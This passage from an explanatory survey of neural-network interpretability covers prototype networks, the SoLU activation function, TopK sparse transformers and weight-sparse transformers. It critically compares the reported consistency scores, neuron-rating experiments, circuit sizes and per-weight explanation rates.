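where e₁ to e₅ are the axes of class c. This target rewards evidence spread over all five. Evidence of a given strength counts in full when it is evenly spread, but only 1/√5 as much, or 45 percent, when it sits on one axis.

Keeping a class's prototypes at right angles does little by itself to make them peak at different positions. Carretero and colleagues measured how often a class's prototypes peaked at the same grid position, on a scale where 100 percent means all five coincide. Without competition, the score was 77 percent on the bird dataset and between 72 and 94 percent on the other four. With competition, it was 1.7 percent on the bird dataset and no more than 5 percent on any dataset. However, a low score only means that the positions differ, and two neighbouring positions can both lie on a bird's head.

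Both papers report consistency and stability scores on CUB. The table includes Zhu and colleagues' scores for ProtoPNet to show how much the figures depend on the set-up.

| Reported by | Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | ProtoPNet | 1.3% | 63.8% |
| Carretero and colleagues | ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| | PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| | LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% |
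| | OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | ProtoPNet | 56.0% | 42.0% |
| | TesNet | 61.5% | 41.8% |
| | AMP | 76.8% | 49.2% |

ProtoPNet's reported consistency is 1, 28 or 56 percent, depending on the source, so AMP's 77 percent can't be compared with OPAL's 51 percent. Even within Carretero and colleagues' section of the table, some scores come from earlier papers. LucidPPN has the best consistency in that section, but it uses a separate model trained to find parts.

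Comparisons within a single design are more reliable. Removing the right-angle rule from AMP lowered its consistency from 77 to 65 percent and its accuracy from 88.4 to 85.2 percent. Removing two parts of OPAL, the competition and the step that keeps the highest value, lowered its consistency from 51 to 40 percent but its accuracy only from 85.6 to 85.0 percent. Jia and colleagues asked 50 people to rate explanations, and AMP scored higher than ProtoPNet and TesNet on variety, sufficiency and brevity.

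Neither design guarantees that the rectangle marked on the photograph contains all the pixels that affected the score. Carretero and colleagues describe the patch behind each OPAL score as the exact evidence for it, but they find the patch by scaling a grid position up to the size of the photograph. The backbone's description of that position can depend on pixels far outside the patch.

Part labels are also scarce. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, but could measure consistency only on the birds, because the other four datasets don't label parts. This makes the 50 percent consistency that Jia and colleagues report for AMP on the same car dataset hard to interpret. To calculate these scores for most photographs, including the medical images that prototype networks are often meant for, someone would first have to mark the parts by hand.

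## SoLU, an activation function meant to give neurons one meaning

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks fix in advance what kind of thing each unit stands for. That is harder to do for a language model, which has to handle almost any text and needs more concepts than anyone could list. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the activation function so that a network does better when it gives a feature its own neuron. They supplied no concepts or labels, so training determines which features get their own neuron, and people have to work out afterwards what each neuron responds to.

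The researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic and wanted to understand transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers process each token separately. They had already explained how very small transformers without MLP layers work, but had made almost no progress on even the first MLP layer of any model, because so many of its neurons seemed polysemantic. They suspected that superposition was the cause, and later studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

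### How the neurons compete

The usual activation function in these models is GeLU, which is roughly x · σ(1.7x), where x is the neuron's input and σ is the sigmoid function. The output is almost equal to x when x is well above zero and close to zero when x is well below. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input.

Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, the calculation that turned the totals for the two tanagers and the cardinal into probabilities:

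SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

Here x is the list of values for all the neurons in the layer. Softmax gives each neuron a share. The shares add up to 1, so raising one neuron's value lowers the others' shares. SoLU (short for softmax linear unit) then multiplies each neuron's value by its share. The table shows three examples from the paper, for a layer of four neurons.

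| Values before SoLU | Shares | Values after SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

The paper rounds the first two results to (2, 0, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0). In the first row, the two strong neurons reduce the weak ones almost to zero and halve each other. In the second, the only active neuron keeps nearly all of its value. In the third, four equally active neurons each lose three quarters of their value.

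SoLU therefore preserves a feature best when the feature has a neuron to itself. Suppose the network can store a feature across four neurons as either (4, 0, 0, 0) or (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 4. SoLU shrinks the first to length 3.79 and the second to length 1. If later layers need a strong signal, training should favour the first arrangement.

Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the competition is much stronger than in these examples. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a single 4 among zeros would keep less than 2 percent of its value, while a 10 would keep 88 percent. In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues split each layer into blocks to spread the work over several processors, so neurons competed only within their own block. They noticed no substantial effect from this split on the neurons' readability or the models' performance.

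### What raters could explain in two minutes

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, three of the researchers rated neurons from five pairs of models. The models in each pair were the same size, with 1, 16, 24, 40 or 64 layers, and only one of them used SoLU. The researchers rated 600 neurons, 60 chosen at random from each model, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from.

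For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 passages of text that activated it strongly, with each token shaded red according to how strongly the neuron activated on it. The rater spent one to two minutes looking for a pattern. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music.

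In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters found an explanation for about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons, compared with about 35 percent of the ordinary ones. With 240 neurons of each kind, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent, or 25 and 20 neurons out of 60, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

So about 40 percent of the neurons stayed unexplained in the models where SoLU worked best, and 58 percent in the largest one.

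SoLU gave a strong gain in a model with 12 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers learned in training), but helped little in the largest model, which had about 50 billion. Elhage and colleagues don't know why. The largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, which matches the researchers' informal impression. Or something about training very deep models may weaken the effect.

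Two of the raters accepted about 40 percent of the ordinary neurons and 60 percent of the SoLU ones, while the third accepted 20 and 60 percent. The researchers discussed the difference afterwards and thought the third rater had been stricter and less willing to ignore weak activations.

The SoLU models also had an extra step, LayerNorm, after the activation function. To separate the two effects, the researchers rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. The result was about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the extra LayerNorm may account for a good part of the gain.

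### Neurons for three kinds of "die"

Many of the readable neurons had specific meanings. In the early layers, some responded to words made of several tokens, such as "Trend" followed by "ing". Three separate neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, but none responded to it in English. In the middle layers, one neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. Some neurons near the end of the network helped write a word one token at a time, for example by making "rag" more likely after "st" in "stragglers".

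The one-layer model allowed a better check than reading examples. Apart from the effect of LayerNorm, each neuron in it changes the score of each possible next token by a fixed amount per unit of activation, which researchers can calculate directly from the weights. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, a way of writing computer data as a jumble of letters and digits. Based on its weights, it made similar jumbles more likely to come next and common English words less likely.

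That is much stronger evidence than a list of passages, because it shows what the neuron does to the output. In deeper models, a neuron also affects later layers, so one set of weights doesn't show its whole effect. Elhage and colleagues say they are not very confident in most of their explanations of individual neurons.

### How LayerNorm lets hidden features through

Models that used SoLU without any other change performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Superposition would explain this, since a network that can't use it has room for fewer features.

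The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's values for one token from each value, then divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, so the output has the same spread however small the values were. With this step, SoLU models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger. They seemed to do better at arithmetic and worse on a set of trivia questions, with no overall trend. Training was less than 1 percent slower.

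The researchers added LayerNorm because they thought it might make training easier. They now believe it helped at least partly by making superposition possible again. Suppose a feature has no neuron of its own, and the network stores it as the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) over four neurons. The shares are 0.44 for each of the first two neurons and 0.06 for each of the others, so SoLU reduces the pattern to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06). These values have an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25. LayerNorm therefore turns 0.44 into (0.44 − 0.19)/0.25 = 1, and −0.06 into (−0.06 − 0.19)/0.25 = −1, so the next layer receives the original pattern.

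The recovery is exact here because the pattern contains only two different values. More complicated patterns come back distorted, but LayerNorm still makes them large again. The exception is a pattern with the same value everywhere, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), which becomes zero when LayerNorm subtracts the average.

The next table compares this pattern with a feature represented by the first neuron alone. In the last row, both features are present, so their values add together.

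| Feature present | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with its own neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| One spread over four neurons | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both | (5, 1, −1, −1) | (4.89, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

When a feature with its own neuron and a feature spread across many neurons are both present, the spread-out one almost disappears, and LayerNorm doesn't restore it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU may therefore create two tiers of features. Those with their own neurons would dominate whenever they are present, while the others would have a large effect only when no such feature is active.

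Someone inspecting the network could easily miss the second tier. The researchers read each neuron's activation after SoLU but before LayerNorm, while the rest of the network receives it after LayerNorm. If a neuron often reaches 3.79, an inspector will probably treat a value of 0.44 as noise, but the next layer receives it at more than half the strength of the neuron's main feature (1 compared with 1.73).

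The formula shows how far the two sets of values can differ. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, and LayerNorm gives the same result whether or not all its inputs have been divided by the same number. So

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · e^x)

where LN stands for LayerNorm. The sum that makes the neurons compete for shares has no effect on what the next layer receives. It changes only the numbers that people look at. The exponential e^x still matters, because it makes high values much higher than the rest, and this is why the spread-out feature disappears in the last row of the table.

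The recovery in performance is also evidence that the network uses superposition. If a network gets worse when superposition is prevented and improves when it is allowed again, the network was probably using it. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and LayerNorm could also have helped for the reason they originally added it.

SoLU and GeLU models that perform equally well may still differ internally. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the first layers of a small SoLU model to the last layers of a small GeLU model, and vice versa, with a single trained layer of weights between them. At every layer they tried, the combined model predicted text worse when the SoLU layers came first. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much the hidden layers can represent, in a way that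 ordinary performance tests don't reveal. Their models had only three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters, so we can't tell whether the same is true of large ones.

### A neuron for "left" and "right"

To look for hidden features in trained models, Elhage and colleagues collected examples from each neuron's whole range of activations, measured once before LayerNorm and once after it. For neurons that had seemed readable, the examples from after LayerNorm included many more that did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning. The difference was largest among weak activations.

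One researcher then looked more closely at a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this explanation. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it.

This is what we would expect if LayerNorm enlarges spread-out features. In the table above, the first neuron's activation is more than eight times as high for its main feature as for the spread-out one before LayerNorm, but less than twice as high afterward. Examples of the spread-out feature therefore move higher in the neuron's activation range and mix with examples of its main feature.

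The researcher did this sorting informally and knew which examples came from which side of LayerNorm, so his expectations could have influenced the result. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this but thought the effect was too striking to be only bias. The experiment also covered only one neuron and didn't measure how much of the model's performance depends on the hidden features. The 30 to 50 percent penalty without LayerNorm suggests that much of it could. A direct test would set the weak activations to zero before LayerNorm and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

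### Why the strongest examples are a poor guide

The rating experiment could not have detected this problem, because raters saw only passages that activated a neuron strongly. SoLU is designed to change strong activations, so the test measured the part of a neuron's behaviour most likely to improve.

For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for "left" and "right" and 0.5 for Spanish verbs, and that the verbs are 50 times as common as the two words combined. The top 20 passages would all contain "left" or "right", and a rater would mark the neuron as interpretable. But Spanish verbs would cause 98 percent of its activations and account for five times as much of its total activation as the two words.

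Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least for designs that try to make strong activations monosemantic. They say the measure is probably not a good guide for designing monosemantic networks. In a later paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, they looked at examples from the full range of activations instead.

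The raters also saw no passages in which a neuron should have been active but wasn't, unless one happened to appear near a strong activation. A neuron labelled "phrases about music" might respond only to phrases about jazz concerts, and nothing in the test would reveal this. (Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment with BERT gives another reason to distrust such examples.)

Weak activations cause the same trouble in ordinary language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, with the units of a transcoder. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP layer using many units, few of which are active at once. The paper's score measures how easy it is to tell one unit's examples from another's. With only the strongest examples, the neurons scored about as well as the transcoder's units.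 With examples from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than those of the transcoder's units.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron can help detect something that never appears among its strongest examples. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they selected the neurons that best indicated whether the phrase was present. These neurons did so very well, with an average AUC of 0.988. But when the researchers checked the passage that activated each neuron most, the neuron was almost never responding to the phrase. The transcoder's units passed this check for about three quarters of the phrases.

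Researchers have nevertheless used SoLU models to develop tools that rely on passages that strongly activate a neuron. For *Neuron to Graph* (2023), Foote, Nanda and colleagues chose a six-layer SoLU model with 18,432 neurons because they expected its neurons to be easier to interpret. For each neuron, their program starts with such passages and cuts each one down to the shortest stretch of text that still produces at least half the activation. It then finds which remaining words matter, tries similar words in their place and combines the results in a diagram. One diagram shows a neuron that responds to "except" after certain other words.

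The program built a diagram for every neuron in about 48 hours on a single graphics card, an advantage over human raters. The diagrams also predicted activations better than two simpler methods. But Foote and colleagues built each diagram from ten of a neuron's 20 strongest passages and tested it on the other ten. They warn that such passages can make a neuron look simpler than it is, and their own test has the same limitation. A diagram could correctly predict the neuron's activations on all ten test passages without describing the weak activations that LayerNorm enlarges.

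### Whether SoLU was still a net gain

Elhage and colleagues warn that SoLU may make the features without their own neurons harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model, and that someone who looks only at the SoLU activations could wrongly think they understood everything in the layer. In its summary of the work, Anthropic acknowledges this tradeoff but still calls SoLU a net win, because it substantially increases the share of neurons that people can understand.

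The researchers defend SoLU mostly by what it made possible in practice. In the models with up to 40 layers, raters could explain about 1.7 times as many neurons as before. The researchers came to understand many neurons in the early layers, where they had previously been stuck, and learned what kinds of features to expect at different depths. They consider SoLU itself less important than the general result that two networks can perform equally well even when one is much easier to read. That result is a reason to look for other designs that help.

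Having 60 readable neurons in a hundred instead of 35 is a good reason to use SoLU to find out what some of a network's neurons do. It is a weaker reason if the aim is to trust every unit, or to rule out that a model relies on a particular feature. The features that SoLU leaves hard to see could include the one that matters, and their activations look small enough to ignore.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that readable neurons would not be enough by themselves. A large language model has millions of neurons, and even if people could explain every one, they would still need a way to summarise the explanations before they could say much about the whole model.

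Researchers in 2026 mostly treat SoLU as an early attempt with a known weakness. Barez and colleagues argue that the LayerNorm problem suggests that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for instance by setting most of its weights to zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) object that making activations small does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, and can hide the neurons that have several. Their own model therefore sets all but a fixed number of activations to exactly zero.

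*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a design that doesn't use SoLU but has a similar limit. Each unit combines two inputs with a logical rule, either "A and B" or "A and not B". A person can always read the rule, but A and B are usually polysemantic, and only a small share of the units can be read directly.

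## Language models in which few neurons or weights are active

SoLU only made weak activations small, so LayerNorm could enlarge them again before the next layer. In the Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues set the weak activations to exactly zero, which leaves nothing to enlarge. Nobody chooses the neurons' meanings in advance, which is also true of SoLU but not of Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts. Other researchers instead set most of a network's weights to zero, or divide its layers into many parts and run only a few parts for each token.

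### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The Sparse Transformer uses a TopK gate, which keeps the K largest activations in an MLP layer and turns the rest into zeros:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Here x is the list of numbers that represents a token, and V_in and V_out are the weights into and out of the neurons. Suppose a layer has six neurons with activations (0.9, 0.1, 2.3, 0, 0.4, 1.7) and K is 2. The gate keeps the two largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which gives (0, 0, 2.3, 0, 0, 1.7). Each of these two neurons then adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the layer's output, so anyone can see which neurons produced the output and how much each one added.

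Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. All have five layers, and they differ only in the number of neurons in each MLP layer and in K, the number of those neurons that can be active for any token. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and a K of 8.

The gate limits how many neurons are active but doesn't constrain what each one represents. A neuron could still respond to two features that never occur together, and the network could spread one feature over several of the eight active neurons. The researchers expect training to favour specialised neurons when there are many to choose from and few can be active, but they had to test this.

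In earlier work, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) trained small networks to recover 512 artificial features from 64 numbers. Because the features were known, the researchers could check every neuron. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss whether most of their neurons were monosemantic or polysemantic, and which kind they learned depended on details such as the size of the training steps. Starting each neuron with a negative bias, which works like a threshold for activation, reliably led to monosemantic neurons on this task. But even the best networks kept a band of about 64 highly polysemantic neurons. Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation, and a simple attempt to reduce that computation with sparsity made the loss much worse.

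### How a language model grades the neurons

Nobody knows the correct features of children's stories, so Korznikov and colleagues used an automatic score called AutoInterp. They picked 100 neurons at random, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the passages that most activated each neuron, and had it write a description of the neuron. They then gave it 20 new passages, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that didn't, and had it tell them apart using only the description. The score is the average share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

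| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer (K = 8) | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

"Dense" means the model has no TopK gate. GPT-4o-mini sorted about 17 of 20 passages correctly for the sparse model's neurons and about 12 for neurons in the dense model with the same loss. It sorted only slightly more correctly for the dense model of equal width, so most of the gain comes from the gate rather than the extra neurons.

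This is a better test than the one for SoLU because it includes passages that should not activate the neuron and some that activate it only moderately. But the researchers sampled the active passages in proportion to activation strength, so weak activations still count for little. If a tenth of a neuron's total activation came from a second, unrelated feature, about one of the ten active passages would show that feature, and the neuron could still score 0.95. A description can also be too broad without lowering the score. "Sounds" would work nearly as well as "loud noises" if the passages that should not activate the neuron never mention sounds.

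Individual neurons' scores could also vary widely around the average of 0.866. If 73 neurons had perfect descriptions and 27 had useless ones, the average would be almost the same. The reported interval suggests that neurons do differ a lot, assuming the researchers calculated it across neurons in the usual way. If all 100 neurons had the same true accuracy, testing each on 20 passages would give an interval of about 0.015 either side of the average, but the reported one extends about 0.045 either side. The five layers have 40,960 neurons in total, so more than 99 percent were not graded.

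The researchers also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. With a sample this small, up to 14 percent of all the neurons, or about 5,700, could still be unreadable, at 95 percent confidence.

Their examples also show that a neuron can be among the top eight that the gate keeps and still be only weakly active, and its meaning may then be less clear. One neuron responds most to the colon or dash that introduces a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also responds, at about a tenth of its highest activation, to "that" in "One day she heard that" and to "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

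### Small circuits and spare routes

If each neuron has one meaning, a few of them might be enough to explain a whole prediction. Korznikov and colleagues looked for such groups of neurons, called circuits. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and it predicted "eat" with a probability of 98 percent. A search program then ranked the neurons by their effect on that prediction and added them to a circuit one at a time.

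They judged each circuit by two ratios. Faithfulness is the probability of the word when only the circuit's neurons are working, divided by the usual probability. Completeness is the probability of the word when only the circuit's neurons are switched off, divided by the usual probability. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Eleven neurons were enough for the model to predict "eat". Some respond to words in the prompt, one responds to a character being hungry, and others make verbs for eating more likely. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value sharply lowered the probability of "eat" and raised that of unrelated verbs such as "spin". Switching off 11 randomly chosen neurons hardly changed the prediction.

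The researchers repeated the search for 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95. The median was 12 neurons. The table shows four of the 16 circuits.

| Prompt ends with | Prediction | Neurons in circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "looking for something to" | eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| "sitting at the dinner" | table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
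| "opened the book and started to" | read | 10 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| "brushed her hair and looked in the" | mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

Three neurons can produce "mirror" almost by themselves, but when they are off, the model still predicts it with 90 percent of the usual probability. With 20 neurons off, it keeps 62 percent. Other neurons must therefore support the same answer, as Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge. The three-neuron circuit shows only one of the ways the model can reach the answer.

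The circuits also contain only MLP neurons. The attention layers keep running in every test, and the design does not give their internal values a meaning.

Small circuits may not require a special design. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through the MLP neurons of ordinary language models and found that these neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a long, learned list. Korznikov and colleagues report circuit sizes only for their sparse model, so we can't tell how much the gate contributes to the small size.

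### What the zeros cost

The 35 models let the researchers estimate how loss depends on the width of the layers and on K. They fitted

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where L is the loss on new stories and M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and a layer 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models could be very sparse without predicting worse.

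However, that is the effect of making an already sparse model sparser. The main sparse model needs 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024. It also has to compute all 8,192 activations before the gate can select the largest, so the zeros save little work at that step.

Wider layers produce more dead neurons, which almost never activate. During training, the program gave new random weights to any neuron that was active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. Even so, about 1,400 neurons in the main model, or 3.5 percent, were dead at the end. With twice as many neurons and the same K, 22.9 percent were dead. Dead neurons do no harm, but they have no meaning to explain, and they waste the width that was meant to compensate for the sparsity.

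The models are also tiny and were trained only on children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues say that a model of this size cannot form features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world, so we don't know whether such features would get their own neurons.

### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues used the Sparse Transformer to test where polysemantic neurons come from. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the model's middle MLP layer, which has 8,192. The copy was fairly accurate, with an error equal to about 8 percent of the variation in the original's output.

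They then measured which sparse neurons tend to be active when a given dense neuron is. For each dense neuron, they expressed the average activation of each sparse neuron as a share of the total. About 150 sparse neurons were needed to account for 80 percent of that total, and each sparse neuron was concentrated in about 20 dense ones. One dense neuron combined separate sparse neurons for parts of the body, verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

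Two neurons can be active together by coincidence, so the researchers also looked for the mixing in the weights. The weights of each dense neuron pointed in roughly the same direction as the average of the weights of the sparse neurons it mixes. The cosine similarity was 0.60, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the neurons.

This shows that compressing many specialised neurons into fewer can produce polysemantic neurons in a model of real text. But the dense layer learned to copy a sparse one rather than to predict words by itself, so ordinary models may acquire their polysemantic neurons differently. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has yet measured how much each possible cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

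Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test methods that look for features in a trained model. They applied a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder to the same layer and measured how closely each recovered what the sparse neurons add to the output. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Conditions were close to ideal for the autoencoder, because each method had exactly as many units as the layer had neurons and the layer's output was a sum of eight contributions. In an ordinary model, nobody would notice these errors because there would be no true neurons to compare with.

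### Removing connections instead of activations

A neuron is hard to explain if it is connected to everything in the neighbouring layers, even when it rarely activates. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI therefore removed most of the connections in their models, which they trained on Python code.

After each training step, their program sets all but the largest weights in every table of weights to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually reduces the number until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 is left. The models also mildly limit activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero. A neuron with few connections can read and change only a few numbers, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many places.

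To test whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a program to search for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

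In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects that a quotation has opened and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Its four main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough that a person could inspect them all.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake, which is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram. The model averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and closes a list with two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they expected the model to use too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

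Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even in the quotation-mark circuit, some parts had other meanings elsewhere in the training data. In more complex tasks, the model still spread concepts over several parts that also did other jobs.

The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, partly because many neurons stop activating during training. This penalty is much larger than the Sparse Transformer's. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls this "a terrible cost" but values the certainty that the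 parts interact only through a few connections.

Sparse models might help explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they describe these results as preliminary.

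### A readable circuit may not be the one the model uses

Searching for the smallest circuit can produce one that does the task differently from the whole model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results and reports evidence that the circuits do not match what the models compute.

Gao and colleagues accept that holding the rest of the model at its average is an imperfect test, but they found that removing a circuit's parts from an otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance. This shows that the parts are necessary, but not that they work as diagrammed. The bracket circuit has the best support, because it predicted how the whole model would behave on new text. The same kind of check would be useful for the other circuits.

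### Explaining one weight at a time

When most weights are zero, researchers might hope to explain each of the remaining ones. A weight isn't a unit in the usual sense, because it stays fixed while activations change with the input, but it can be explained in much the same way. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when each weight matters.

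Their program sets one weight to zero and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads those passages and writes up to 100 short computer functions that each return yes or no for any position in a text. For one weight, the best function returns yes at the words "import" and "from".

Two checks then test each function f. Recovery restores the weight only where the function answers yes, and measures how much of the lost performance comes back. Inverse does the same where it answers no:

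recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0)/ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE_0)/ΔCE

CE is the model's loss. CE_0 is the loss of the normal model, and ΔCE is the increase in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. CE_f and CE_¬f are the losses when the weight works only at the "yes" positions and only at the "no" positions. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and inverse is at most 0.25.

Suppose, for illustration, that the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight at only the "yes" positions lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it at only the "no" positions lowers the loss to 2.3408, inverse is 0.2. With these two scores, the weight passes.

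The second check adds limited information, because a weight that passes one check will usually pass the other. In most of the examples Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim show, recovery and inverse add up to roughly 1. A function that always answers yes has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, so it would pass both checks without explaining anything. They rule it out with a separate limit, which allows a function to answer yes for at most half of all positions.

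The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed in samples from each model's MLP layers. Drori's two models have the same design, but only one has sparse weights. Pythia-70m is an ordinary dense language model.

| Model | Same text as for writing the function | New text | Reliably, over ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
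| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is wider under the strictest test, which is good evidence that sparse weights are easier to explain. But at least 85 percent of the non-zero weights still lack a reliable explanation under that test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The abstract gives 12 to 31 percent as the share of weights that can be explained, which matches none of these columns.

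Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in these models have explanations, but that total includes weights that are zero. If 99 percent of the weights are zero and 15 percent of the rest have explanations, 99.15 percent of all weights count as explained. The remaining 0.85 percent could still account for most of the model's computation.

The percentages depend on the method as well as the weights. Different language models gave rates up to 30 points apart, although the four models stayed in the same order. The functions are also limited to nearby words. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 with functions that used only the current token, and 0.83 with functions that could use tokens up to eight positions back. Some of the failures may therefore have simple explanations that the functions can't express.

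Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the function describes when the weight matters but not what it does. The method is still useful for examining a neuron's input weights. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its input weights raise its activation for those verbs, while others lower it for verbs of thought such as "believed". The label "speech verbs" would not cover the second group of weights.

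### Less polysemantic is not the same as monosemantic

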